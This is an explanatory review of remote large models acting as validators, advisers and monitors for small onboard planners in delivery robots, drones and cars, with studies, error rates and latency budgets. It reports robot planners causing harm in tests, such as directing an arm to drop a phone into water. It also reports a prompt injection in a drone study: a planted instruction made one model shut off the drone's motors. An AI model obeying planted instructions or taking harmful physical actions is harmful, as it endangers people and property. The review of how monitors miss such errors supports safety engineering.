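# Remote large models as validators of onboard planners in safety-critical systems

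## What is a remote validator, and why put one behind an onboard planner?

Cars, drones and delivery robots increasingly choose their manoeuvres with small AI models that run on board. A remote validator is a larger model, running in a data centre, that checks whether the chosen manoeuvre is acceptable. It can interpret more of what is happening and handle a wider range of situations than the onboard model, but it depends on a radio link, while the onboard model works without a network.

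Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a city pavement towards a crime scene where police are working. Its cameras register two people in uniform, a parked van and a flat grey surface with room to pass, and the onboard model plans to carry straight on. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026), written by the head of autonomous delivery at the robot company Avride, describes this weakness. Onboard models can recognise a police officer, but telling an officer guarding a crime scene from one on the way home requires understanding the whole situation. Fresh cement is similarly easy to miss because it looks like any other grey pavement.

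Delivery robots have entered police scenes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 350* describes a Serve Robotics robot rolling through a taped-off crime scene. In June 2026 a DoorDash robot entered an active police operation in Chandler, Arizona, and kept moving towards the perimeter despite commands to turn round, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, a report on the police news site Officer.com. Moritz, a legal writer at FindLaw, quotes DoorDash as saying that the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting. A technician eventually took it away in a truck.

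The onboard planner is the model or program on the machine that chooses its next manoeuvre or sequence of actions; here its plan is to continue along the pavement. A separate, faster controller balances the robot and turns the wheels. The remote validator receives the plan, usually with camera images, and returns a verdict of accept, reject, or flag for a closer look. The verdict deadline is the latest moment at which the verdict can still change the outcome, which here is the last moment the robot can stop short of the scene. If the validator rejects the plan or no verdict arrives in time, the machine adopts a fallback, such as slowing, stopping, hovering or landing. The Chandler case shows that the right fallback depends on where the machine is, since stopping is a sensible default on a pavement but a poor one inside a police cordon.

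### Why the onboard model is small

The large model could instead run on the machine itself. According to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), this would require more memory and electrical power, produce more heat, slow the model's answers and, on a mobile machine, change how its weight is distributed. A model that answers too slowly is no use in a fast control loop, however good its answers are.

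In November 2026, Michelson, Muric and colleagues measured some of these limits in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*. UAVBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about drone missions, each with seven options. In one question, a fixed-wing drone is flying a search pattern near an airport in a rising crosswind, with poor satellite positioning and 30% of its battery in reserve. Climbing to 180 metres would exceed the maximum permitted height, and dropping to 25 metres would go below the minimum. The best option, according to the answer key, is to descend to 60 metres and change the spacing of the search lines, although returning home at once looks prudent.

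The team ran 24 model configurations on an Apple Mac, over the same 2,000 questions. The best was H2O Lightning 4B, a four-billion-parameter model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It got 77.65% right, while answering C every time would score 25.30%. That is respectable for a model of its size, but the model still made 447 wrong decisions.

The next tests used a Qualcomm robotics board of the kind a drone might carry, with about 5.25 GiB of usable memory. Two text-generating models that took 0.3 and 0.5 seconds per question on the Mac took 4.0 and 6.3 seconds on the board, roughly 12 times as long. H2O Lightning slowed by a factor of 17, from just under a second to 16.8 seconds. A drone cruising at 15 metres per second covers about 250 metres in those 16.8 seconds.

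H2O Lightning was also the only one of the four decision models that answered any questions on the board. The other three were ruled out by problems that nobody could have predicted from their parameter counts. The board's software could not compile the smallest, GLiDE 0.4B, for its graphics processor. The export tool lacked a mathematical operation that GLiDE 0.8B needs. Liquid d1 could be converted, but its probabilities shifted by up to 0.002, about twice the tolerance the team had fixed beforehand, so they did not run it. Even H2O Lightning had to run partly on the ordinary processor, because the runtime limits each graphics-memory allocation to 256 MiB and one block of the model needs about 497 MiB.

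More important for checking such a planner, the same file of LFM2 2.6B, one of the text-writing models, answered 224 of 1,999 questions differently on the two machines, although its scores were almost the same (69.3% and 68.3%). The differences recurred every time the team repeated a sample of them. A planner on a drone therefore makes somewhat different mistakes from its copy in the laboratory, and a validator has to catch the ones made on the drone.

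On this benchmark, a larger model helps less than one might expect. Michelson and colleagues recomputed the scores published with UAVBench for large hosted models. The best, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reached 83.55%, GPT-5 Chat 80.15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76.75%, slightly below H2O Lightning. Newer models have since replaced these, and the comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ. UAVBench also gives every model the drone's altitude and battery level in words, whereas the hard part for the delivery robot is working out what the scene is. Still, a few points of average accuracy would be a weak reason to make a safety function depend on a radio link and a data centre. A better reason, if true, is that the large model correctly handles the particular cases the small one gets wrong.

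### Five jobs that look alike

People describe very different arrangements as a large model "supervising" a small one. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews how autonomous systems use large language models, sorts the uses into eight roles, and points out that the role determines what one has to measure. For checking a planner, we need to distinguish five jobs.

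A validator judges a plan that already exists. In the pavement case, it receives the plan "continue straight on" and returns "reject". Its quality is measured by how often its verdicts are correct.

An adviser suggests a plan, such as crossing the road and going round the block. The planner may follow or ignore the suggestion, and a sound suggestion does not show that the planner's own choice was unsafe. The natural measure of an adviser is the share of its suggestions that are sound.

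A router chooses which model should answer, for instance the onboard model when the pavement is empty and the remote model when it is crowded. It does not evaluate any plans. It typically fails by leaving a hard case to the onboard model because the case looked easy.

In distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher, before the machine leaves the factory. The small model doesn't need a network connection to the teacher afterwards, but it may inherit the teacher's mistakes. If the same large model later serves as the validator, it may miss those mistakes.

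A remote human assistant looks at the camera feed and decides what to do. Avride's cloud model, for example, alerts such an assistant and does not drive the robot. These assistants also make mistakes. According to one headline among the AI Incident Database's reports on the Serve robot, it made the crossing because humans told it to go.

One system can combine several of these jobs, and one model can do two of them. The remote model's authority also varies. It may have a remote veto, which means the machine cannot proceed without its acceptance, or it may only give a warning that the machine or an operator weighs with everything else. In most systems that companies and researchers have described so far, the remote model only advises or warns, and the last check before the machine moves stays onboard.

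### Misses and false alarms

A validator can be wrong in two ways. It can accept an unsafe plan, which is a miss, or it can reject or flag a safe one, which is a false alarm. To count either, someone must first define "unsafe". Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use a strict physical definition for cars: a planned path is unsafe if following it without replanning leads to a collision within a fixed number of time steps. The two rates are then conditional probabilities:

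- miss rate = P(validator accepts | plan is unsafe)
- false-alarm rate = P(validator rejects or flags | plan is safe)

The monitor is built on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. It can return "safe", "unsafe", or both labels when it cannot decide between them, and any answer that includes "unsafe" counts as an alarm. The designer first sets a ceiling on the miss rate and only then tries to reduce false alarms.

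Numbers for the table come from a 2023 experiment in which Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans for rearranging toy blocks and then judge them, with an exact rule-checking program as the reference. "Unsafe" here means only that the plan broke the rules or missed the goal. Samani and Atkeson give the counts for 100 plans.

| | Plan is in fact unsafe (45) | Plan is in fact safe (55) |
|---|---|---|
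| **Validator accepts** | Miss: 38 | Correct acceptance: 54 |
| **Validator rejects or flags** | Correct rejection: 7 | False alarm: 1 |

The miss rate is 38 out of 45, or 84%. The false-alarm rate is 1 out of 55, or about 2%, though a validator that accepted every plan would have had no false alarms. Seven of the validator's eight rejections were correct, so a rejection was useful evidence that a plan was bad. An acceptance was little evidence that a plan was good, because 41% of the accepted plans were bad, compared with 45% of all plans before the check. A single accuracy score would hide this difference. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these figures should not be read as typical of current models.

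The bad plans in the experiment were GPT-4's own rather than errors invented by a tester, so 84% is the miss rate on the planner's own errors. This is the extreme case, in which the planner and validator are the same model.

False alarms matter as well as misses, even at a low rate, because safe plans far outnumber unsafe ones. Suppose one plan in a thousand is unsafe, and a validator catches every unsafe plan but also rejects 2% of the safe ones. It will stop the machine without cause about 20 times for each time it is right. Operators learn to ignore alarms like that, and a car that brakes for no reason on a fast road creates a new danger.

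### A complex checker over a simpler planner

For decades, engineers have put checks over controllers they could not fully trust, an approach known generally as runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form as a monitor that watches the machine's state and the main controller's output, and a backup controller that takes over or corrects the command when safety requires it. The main controller can be a program or a person.

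The paper's opening example is an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016. The student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three orders to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system on board detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The instructor was in effect a remote adviser who knew what to do but could not move the controls.

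The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains its principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting routine that they cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and they start a timer. When the routine finishes, a short verified program checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or the timer runs out, the slow routine sorts the list. The output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast routine. The validator arrangement has the same parts, namely an untrusted planner, a checker, a deadline and a fallback. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle for flight control. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the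 stability limits of a simpler secondary controller, which uses control laws developed for the 747.

This works because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Sorting a list takes many passes, for example, but one pass is enough to confirm that it is sorted. Hobbs and colleagues note that the assurance mechanism is generally simpler to verify than the controller, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to machines that use large AI models. It separates the learned controller's capability from its authority. The controller may propose any action, but it has authority to act only while a monitor confirms that the conditions for safe operation still hold. The large model stays outside the part of the system that has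 to be trusted.

A remote validator reverses this, because the checker is far larger and harder to analyse than the planner it checks. No one can prove that its verdicts are correct. An update by its developer may change those verdicts, so evidence gathered on the old version may no longer apply.

That is worth accepting because simple checks do not cover this kind of error. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Simplex switching and its relatives, as driving systems use them, work on physical quantities such as distance and speed, and are not built to detect that a model has misread a direction or imagined an object. The delivery robot near the crime scene would pass a distance check because nothing is in its way. Simple rules for meaning are also hard to write. In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues tested a monitor for conflicts between the instructed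 direction and the steering. Its conflict rules never fired, and when combined with their method for enriching the model's text input, the monitor made the driving worse because its limits on the controls cut short evasive manoeuvres.

A large validator may catch errors that a simple monitor cannot, but it lacks the proof that made simple monitors trustworthy. It should supplement the onboard check rather than replace it, and any confidence in it has to be based on measurement.

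The verdict must arrive in time. In Sha's sorting program, a late answer only delays the result, because the list can wait for the slow routine, but a vehicle keeps moving while the images travel to the data centre, the model runs and the answer travels back. *Physical AI* concludes that the machine must be designed so that it never drifts into an unacceptable state merely because it is waiting for remote information.

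The validator must miss few of the unsafe plans this planner actually produces, and raise few enough false alarms that the machine can still do its work.

The validator must also be wrong on different cases from the planner. On the 2,000 UAVBench questions, the small model H2O Lightning got 447 wrong and the large model Qwen3-235B-A22B got about 329 wrong. If the large model checked the small one's answers, and all 329 of its own errors fell on questions the small model also got wrong, it would have the right answer to only 118 of the small model's 447 mistakes, about a quarter. If none of its errors did, it would have the right answer to all 447. The two accuracy scores are compatible with either case. If the errors were unrelated, both models would be wrong on about 74 questions by chance. Errors that coincide more often than that are correlated, and Samani and Atkeson warn that language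 models can make similar errors when they share a model, training data or context.

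## How is the checking arranged in systems that have been built?

A validator that makes different mistakes from the planner is useful only if it receives the plan and the system responds when it finds a fault. Engineers have arranged this in four ways. A gate must approve each action before the machine starts it. A watcher monitors the machine as it works and raises an alarm. Under consultation, the machine runs on its own and contacts the remote model only when something prompts it to. Some systems reverse the roles, so that the remote model proposes the motion and the machine checks it.

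| Arrangement | Who may stop the machine | What the machine does while it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Gate before execution | The gate, by withholding permission | Holds still, because the next action has not started |
| Watcher during execution | The onboard system, or a human whom the watcher alerts | Carries on |
| Consultation on request | Usually only the onboard system | Usually carries on under local rules; a drone may hover |
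| Cloud proposes, machine checks | The onboard check | Uses up the steps it has stored, then holds still |

A gate that runs in a data centre has a true remote veto. In the other arrangements the remote model mostly advises or warns.

### A gate before execution

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes two gates for robots that plan with large models. A decision gate checks the plan for misread intentions or unsafe meaning. If the risk is too high, it blocks the plan, and the robot either replans or asks the user what they meant. An action gate later limits or changes the low-level commands to keep the motion physically safe. Like the design by Zheng and colleagues, this separates proposing an action from the authority to carry it out.

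*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) uses gates of this kind for robot arms working at a table. A task gate reviews the instruction and camera images together and can end the task. An action gate reviews each action before the arm starts it. During longer movements, a commit gate checks operations such as pouring or opening the gripper just before they happen. At each gate, a model returns a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software lets the arm proceed only if the score exceeds a threshold. If an action is rejected, the planner reassesses the scene and proposes another. Each permission covers only one task, action or operation.

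The team first tried a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, at the gates. Each call took about 20 seconds and a task needs ten or more calls, so the arm would have spent over three minutes of each task waiting. They switched to decision models, which return probabilities instead of text and respond quickly. One of the two they adopted, OpenAI's Decisions API, is a hosted service, so a gate built on it is a remote veto. This is practical because an arm over a table, unlike a car in traffic, can usually hold still safely while it waits.

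Zhu and colleagues tested six large models as planners on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical robot. Without the gates, between 9% and 77% of runs ended in harm, counting potential harm such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The gates reduced the harm rate for all six, and four of the planners caused no harm on the physical robot. But thirteen tasks is a small sample, and a planner that caused harm in one task out of five would still complete all thirteen without harm about 5% of the time. The planners and the gates also use the same written safety policy, so both could miss a hazard that the policy omits.

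The planner in LEASH is a large model. A system from the robotics company Galbot, described by Zhu and colleagues, is closer to a small planner checked by a large validator. A robot-control model called π0.5 proposes short sequences of movements, and GPT-6 Astra accepts or corrects them. Success rates on simulated tasks rose substantially. Because Astra can correct proposals, it is an adviser as well as a validator, and success rates alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from catching errors and how much from supplying better ideas. In separate tests by the chipmaker NVIDIA, a call to Astra took about 285 times as long as a call to π0.5.

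### A watcher during execution

Avride's delivery robots keep moving while a remote vision-language model analyzes their camera images, in a process Nefedov described in July 2026. Every few seconds, the robot sends a camera snapshot to the cloud, after onboard software has blurred faces and number plates. The model describes the scene and tags it if it matches any of the unusual or sensitive situations listed in the prompt. A critical tag alerts a remote assistant, who can open the live feed and make sure that the robot gives way to emergency workers or stays out of a restricted area.

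At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a robot covers about seven metres in five seconds. More time passes while the model answers and the assistant reacts, so the arrangement suits hazards visible from a distance.

The watcher assesses the scene rather than the plan. Nefedov's description does not mention sending it the robot's intended path, so it has no plan to accept or reject. This hardly matters at a crime scene, where almost any plan to continue is wrong. The watcher would help less on an ordinary street when the mistake is in the manoeuvre. In Nefedov's illustration, a robot meets first responders moving a patient on a trolley. The robot gives way by itself, so there is no planning error to catch, but the watcher flags the scene and brings in an assistant at the same moment.

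Avride originally built the system to collect training data. Storing all the video from hundreds of robots would be expensive, so cloud models checked the stream every five seconds and picked out rare scenes worth keeping. Nefedov calls the results "exceptionally accurate", and the company later connected the system to live operations. This is the company's own account, and it gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or number of alerts. Data collection is also a lenient test, because a filter that misses half of the unusual scenes still produces a useful dataset, while missing half of the crime scenes would make it a poor safety monitor.

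Avride also avoids committing to one provider and keeps trying new models, so it would have to remeasure any error rate after each change. It aims to eventually run this kind of model on the robot itself, without the network.

### Consultation on request

A car cannot stop to wait for every answer from the cloud, and sending images constantly uses bandwidth and costs money. *Risk-Adaptive Edge-Cloud Visual Reasoning for Communication-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes a self-driving car that contacts the cloud when its onboard models detect a hazard. The onboard models are Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, and YOLO11n, a small detector of road users. The cloud model is OpenAI's gpt-5-mini.

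Qwen3-VL watches short clips from the front camera and reports whether the path is clear, what the hazard is and how it is moving. The software also projects the planned lane onto the image and checks whether each detected road user is standing in it, so that a vehicle in the next lane does not count as an obstacle. Fixed rules turn all this into one of three local policies: proceed, slow or stop. They also set an urgency level, which is 0 for no hazard, 1 for caution, 2 for stop and 3 for a blocked lane. The car sends a request to the cloud if any of these conditions holds:

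- it has just started;
- the urgency level has risen;
- the urgency level is above 0 and at least 3 seconds have passed since the last request;
- at least 10 seconds have passed since the last request, whatever the urgency level.

The 3-second cooldown stops a lasting hazard from triggering too many requests. The 10-second rule is an audit that makes the car send a request even when its onboard models detect nothing wrong.

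Each request contains three camera views, the car's speed and acceleration, the onboard model's reading of the scene and the lane changes that are currently possible. The cloud model recommends a manoeuvre and may add a target speed. It also states its confidence and how long the advice should remain valid. Local software then applies three tests:

- **Confidence.** It discards advice with a confidence below 0.60.
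- **Freshness.** Advice expires after 2 seconds, or 5 seconds for a lane change, and sooner if the cloud model set a shorter limit.
- **Clearance.** For a lane change, the new lane must exist, run in the same direction and have at least 20 metres free ahead and 10 metres behind.

The car keeps driving under its local policy while it waits for a reply, and the request lapses if none comes within 5 seconds. An onboard stop for a moving hazard overrides a lane change that has already begun. As a backup, an automatic emergency brake applies full braking when an obstacle is within 5 metres or a collision is within 1.5 seconds.

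In this system, gpt-5-mini runs in the cloud and gives advice, which the car validates on board. The model never receives a plan to accept or reject, and it cannot stop the car.

The team tested the car in the driving simulator CARLA, in 30-second runs at a cruising speed of 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h). The four scenarios were a clear road, a vehicle in the next lane, a stationary obstacle and a lane closed for roadwork. Each policy had ten runs per scenario, 40 in total. The edge-only policy never contacted the cloud. The periodic policy contacted it about every 3 seconds and had no onboard vision-language model. A run counted as a strict success if the car completed the task with no recorded emergency braking.

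| Policy | Tasks completed | Strict successes | Emergency brakings | Cloud calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-only | 30 of 40 | 24 | 11 | 0 |
| Periodic cloud | 40 of 40 | 29 | 11 | 399 |
| Risk-adaptive | 40 of 40 | 35 | 5 | 183 |

No run ended in a collision. The edge-only car failed all ten roadwork runs because it stopped in front of the closure and stayed there. The cloud therefore helped most clearly by getting a safely stopped car moving again, rather than by catching an unsafe plan.

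The risk-adaptive policy completed as many tasks as the periodic one with 54% fewer calls, and it sent 25 megabytes of images instead of 52. Its lead in strict successes is harder to interpret because the periodic car had no onboard vision-language model, so the policies differed in more than the timing of their calls. The scoring also favours a car that can order a hard stop by itself, because braking did not count as an emergency if the onboard or cloud decision had already commanded equally hard braking. Half of these runs had informed the system's development.

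The largest limitation is that the emergency brake took distances and closing speeds from ground truth, the simulator's own record of where everything was, rather than from cameras or other sensors. The lane projection and the clearance test also relied on simulator geometry. The car therefore avoided collisions with a final safeguard that always had the obstacle's true position.

Ma and colleagues then ran a harder version of the roadwork scenario, in which the closure appears after 5 seconds, under three network conditions. The moderate condition added half a second of delay, with some random variation. The severe one added a second of delay, more variation and 10% packet loss. Each row covers 20 runs.

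| Network | Policy | Tasks completed | Strict successes | Emergency brakings | Cloud calls | Mean time to change lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Periodic | 18 | 17 | 3 | 199 | 5.5 s |
| Normal | Risk-adaptive | 17 | 16 | 1 | 105 | 7.4 s |
| Moderate | Periodic | 16 | 12 | 8 | 196 | 6.0 s |
| Moderate | Risk-adaptive | 17 | 12 | 6 | 102 | 8.8 s |
| Severe | Periodic | 13 | 3 | 17 | 192 | 7.5 s |
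| Severe | Risk-adaptive | 13 | 10 | 5 | 113 | 11.2 s |

Each policy completed 47 of its 60 tasks. The periodic car's 13 failures all ended in emergency braking without a completed lane change. In nine of the risk-adaptive car's 13 failures, it had completed or nearly completed the lane change but did not pass the closure in time, often because its onboard model kept reporting roadwork. Its lane changes also took two to four seconds longer on average. The models' answers and response times varied between runs, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the network. All the runs were in one simulated town without pedestrians, traffic lights or bad weather.

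*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets an explicit rule that the controller never waits for a learned model's output. The model, which runs on the robot or on a nearby server, predicts the results of several possible actions and ranks them, and the controller uses the latest ranking. If that ranking is too old or the link fails, the robot continues with its onboard planner and a simple safety filter. This fallback controller is weaker but respects the same physical limits.

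A drone can hover while it waits for a reply, and *CoDrone* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, December 2025) uses this to hand control to the cloud temporarily. A small onboard network takes greyscale images and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. A nearby server can add an estimate of the distance to objects. The drone consults Qwen-VL-Max, a large vision-language model in the cloud, when the collision probability rises suddenly and the steering changes sharply at the same time, or when the scheduling software has called for the distance estimate twice in a row and both estimates show a high risk of collision straight ahead.

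The drone then stops in mid-air and sends its camera image, and the cloud model calls flight functions directly. In one simulated flight, the drone flew into roadside bushes. The model turned it 120 degrees to the right, moved it 2 metres to the right and turned it back 10 degrees, checking a new image after each step. When the model judged that the drone was back on course, it stopped issuing commands and the onboard network took over again.

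Hovering alone might explain some of the benefit, so the team compared CoDrone with a version that hovered for a fixed time and then resumed without advice. The full system flew up to 62 metres further on average, depending on the network and speed settings, and its navigation quality score was up to 3% higher. The cloud model's advice seems to help, at least in this simulator. But here the remote model acts as a pilot, and Chen and colleagues describe no onboard test of its commands comparable to the clearance test in Ma's car.

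SIGMA, a driving system from October 2026, calls the cloud only if the answer could change the route. Its designers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, point out that an unidentified object far from the car's path may make no difference to the plan. The onboard planner first finds the best path with every uncertain obstacle enlarged for safety, and gives that path a cost based on factors such as deviation from the route and abrupt control movements. The software then samples plausible positions for the obstacles and plans again for each sample. The expected planning gain is the average relative saving:

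expected planning gain = average of (cost with enlarged obstacles − cost in the sampled scene) ÷ cost with enlarged obstacles

Suppose the cautious path costs 100. If half of the sampled scenes allow a path that costs 80 and the other half require one that costs 100, the average gain is 10%. The car calls the cloud if the gain, minus deductions for the call's price and delay, exceeds a threshold and the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. If the reply is late or yields no feasible path, the car keeps its local route.

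On a 110-metre simulated route with four unfamiliar objects, SIGMA called the cloud twice, while a fixed schedule of one call every five seconds made four calls. Over ten runs, SIGMA finished in 22.4 seconds on average, compared with 24.1 seconds for the fixed schedule and 25.9 seconds without the cloud. In another test with a single unfamiliar object, the fixed schedule was slightly faster.

The design assumes that a cloud answer arriving in time is more accurate than the onboard reading. In the experiments, the training data helped make this true. The onboard detector learned 38 classes of object, while the cloud detector learned all 49, including the 11 that counted as unknown to the car. The results therefore show when it is useful to consult a model trained on more classes, but not that a large model will be more accurate on whatever the onboard detector has trouble with on a real road.

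### The cloud proposes and the machine checks

In the reverse case, the robot validates the large model's plans. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, argues that a robot must be able to reject cloud commands that arrive too late or breach its safety limits, and that authority over emergency stops must stay on or near the robot.

*Speculative Policy Orchestration* (Nguyen, Jin and colleagues, March 2026) applies this to a robot arm that needs a new target 50 times a second. A round trip to the cloud takes about 150 milliseconds in the paper's tests, or more than seven control steps. The cloud therefore predicts the next few movements and the state the arm should be in after each, and sends the whole sequence ahead. The arm stores between 2 and 10 steps. Ten steps last 200 milliseconds, which is long enough to cover the round trip.

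Before each step, onboard software compares the arm's actual state with the predicted one. If the difference is within a fixed tolerance, the arm carries out the step. Otherwise the software discards the stored sequence, holds the arm still and requests a new plan from the cloud. The next sequence is shortened in proportion to the error. For example, if the difference was twice the tolerance, a ten-step sequence shrinks to five. The sequence length then grows back one step at a time while the predictions stay within tolerance.

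In simulation, with a predictor built from expert demonstrations, the arm with stored steps always succeeded at stacking blocks and fitting a ring onto a peg, while an arm that waited for the cloud at every step always ran out of time. Neither arm finished a longer task, putting seven groceries in a cupboard, though the arm with stored steps put away six. With learned models of modest accuracy, the method still cut idle time on the ring task by over 60%. It also discarded about 60% fewer cloud predictions than an arm that always stored ten steps. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical robot, where the arm would have to slow down smoothly because an instant stop would strain its joints.

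Like the simple monitors of runtime assurance, this check covers physical quantities and not the meaning of the plan, so an arm that precisely followed a harmful plan would pass every comparison. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 directed an arm to drop a phone into a bowl of water.

The same limit applies to drones. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), a language model issues flight commands, and separate software blocks any that would take the drone beyond a fixed boundary. In 48 of 110 safety trials the model declined to send the command, and in the other 62 the boundary check blocked the flight. But the check only covers where the drone goes, not whether its motors stay on. When an attacker's planted instruction called for the motors to be shut off, one model, Grok-4.20, did so in all ten trials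 with its reasoning switched off, but refused every time with reasoning switched on.

### Confident errors and the choice of trigger

A gate reviews every action, and Avride's watcher checks the street on a timer, so neither depends on the onboard planner to detect a problem. Consultation usually does depend on the planner, and if the planner sends a request only when its confidence is low, its high-confidence errors never reach the validator. For example, a delivery robot that mistakes fresh cement for ordinary pavement sends no request, because its models classify the path as clear.

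This puts a ceiling on what any validator can achieve. If the trigger refers a share *r* of the unsafe plans, and the validator's miss rate on those plans is *m*, then:

share of unsafe plans that go ahead = 1 − r × (1 − m)

Chen and colleagues measured something close to *r* for SIGMA. Its onboard detector flags an object if its confidence is below 0.8. On test images containing classes that the detector had never seen, it flagged 61% of the unfamiliar objects and about 11% of the familiar ones. It had flagged 71% of unfamiliar objects on the images the team used to set the threshold. If a trigger referred unsafe plans at the same 61% rate, 39% of them would get through even with a perfect validator, and 51% would get through with a validator that had a miss rate of 20%. The team considers this level of detection sufficient for finding cases that might merit a cloud call, but it would be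 low for a safety check.

SIGMA's planning gain does not close the gap, because it is higher for calls that would let the car drive less cautiously. If the true scene might be worse than the car assumes, the cost in that sampled scene goes up, which lowers the average gain and makes a call less likely. This is sensible for saving time, but a validator is most needed when the plan is too bold. CoDrone has a related weakness, because both of its triggers depend on the small network's own collision estimate, one directly and the other through scheduling software that takes the estimate as an input.

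Better calibrated confidence scores would help. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system in which a fast robot policy defers to a slower model when its confidence is low, and reports that the gain is larger when the fast policy is better calibrated. The paper also describes a system that calls the larger model when the fast policy's predictions vary too much from one step to the next, which cut calls by 75% on a real robot. Neither method detects a policy that is consistently and confidently wrong. In Ma's car, the vision-language models' confidence scores are uncalibrated.

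Small models may also be poor judges of when they need help. *Empowering Edge Agents* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested this on 128 office-type computer tasks. It compared letting a small model choose when to hand a step to a large cloud model with handing over steps at random moments at the same rate. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, beat random timing by only 1.2%, while more capable models beat it by 3.0% to 4.4%. The tests did not involve robots, but the result is a reason not to let a small planner decide alone when its work should be checked.

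Scheduled audits narrow the gap because they do not depend on the planner's confidence, but how much they help depends on timing. Suppose a hazard becomes visible 5 seconds before the verdict deadline, the onboard models do not flag it, and a reply takes 2 seconds. An audit must then start within the first 3 seconds for its reply to arrive in time. With audits every 10 seconds, as in Ma's car, the chance of that is about 30%. At 11 metres per second, the car travels 110 metres between audits. Audits every 3 seconds would always catch such a hazard in time, provided the cloud model recognised it.

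More frequent audits send more data over the network. On an empty road, auditing every 3 seconds instead of every 10 raises the number of calls from 360 to 1,200 an hour. At the average request size in Ma and colleagues' tests, this increases the images each car sends from about 49 to 164 megabytes an hour. More checks on safe plans also mean more false alarms.

Ma and colleagues compared a car that relied on audits alone with the full risk-adaptive car in five runs of the delayed roadwork scenario. The audit-only car made 15 calls and completed four of the five tasks. The full version made 22 calls and completed all five, and it changed lane sooner in four of them. Five runs are too few to establish a general advantage, but the audit schedule would explain the delay. The closure appeared after 5 seconds and the next audit came at 10, while the full version could call earlier if urgency rose.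 The scenario tests how quickly each car calls the remote model about a hazard that its onboard models can recognise. No scenario in the study was designed around a hazard that those models confidently mistake for a clear road, so the share of confident errors that audits would catch is still unmeasured.

Audits are the only calls a consulting machine makes without detecting a reason to, so people could later review a sample of them to estimate how often the machine makes errors it doesn't detect. The audit request should probably leave out the onboard model's assessment, because a cloud model given the assessment that the road is clear may be more likely to produce the same one. Ma's car sends its onboard model's assessment with the images.

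## How soon must a verdict arrive, and can a remote model meet that deadline?

The reply to an audit or a request is useful only while the machine can still act on it. For a vehicle that may have to stop, the verdict deadline depends on its speed, its brakes and the distance at which its cameras reveal the hazard. A vehicle moving at speed *v* covers *v* × *t* metres during a delay of *t* seconds. Braking at a constant rate *a* then takes a further *v*² ÷ 2*a* metres. A verdict can therefore prevent a collision with a stationary hazard only if:

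sight distance ≥ v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

If a car brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², after a 2-second delay, then at 50 km/h it travels 27.8 metres during the delay and 16.1 metres while braking, about 44 metres in all. At 100 km/h, the total is about 120 metres.

Rearranging the condition gives the longest delay the car can afford:

t ≤ sight distance ÷ v − v ÷ (2a)

If the hazard is recognisable from 100 metres, the car has 6 seconds before it must brake at 50 km/h, but only 1.3 seconds at 100 km/h. For a remote validator, the relevant distance is where the meaning of the scene becomes clear. Suppose a camera detects a person in the road at 100 metres, but the image doesn't show that this is a police officer with a raised hand until the car is 30 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car then has one second before it must brake.

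Periodic snapshots, like those from Avride's robots, can add a full interval to the delay. If snapshots are 5 seconds apart and a reply takes another 5, a pavement robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs about 15 metres of clear pavement plus its short stopping distance.

If the car travelling at 50 km/h brakes gently, at 2 m/s², during its 2-second wait, it needs 32 metres to stop instead of 44. But slowing down for every request would have the same drawback as frequent false alarms.

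### Where the time goes

The delay *t* runs from when the hazard becomes visible to when the brakes take effect. It includes capturing and encoding the image, uploading it, queueing at the data centre, running the model, downloading the answer and checking it on board. Few studies time all of these steps in one system, so the figures below come from several studies.

Image capture can take longer than expected. *OpenGlass* (2026), which describes camera glasses that send pictures to a nearby computer, reports 401 milliseconds for capturing an image and sending it over Wi-Fi. Resizing and packing the image took only about 15 milliseconds.

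Upload time depends on the size of the request and the speed of the link. The average request in Ma and colleagues' driving tests was about 137 kilobytes, or 1.1 megabits. Uploading it takes about a tenth of a second at 10 megabits per second and over a second on a weak link at 1 megabit per second.

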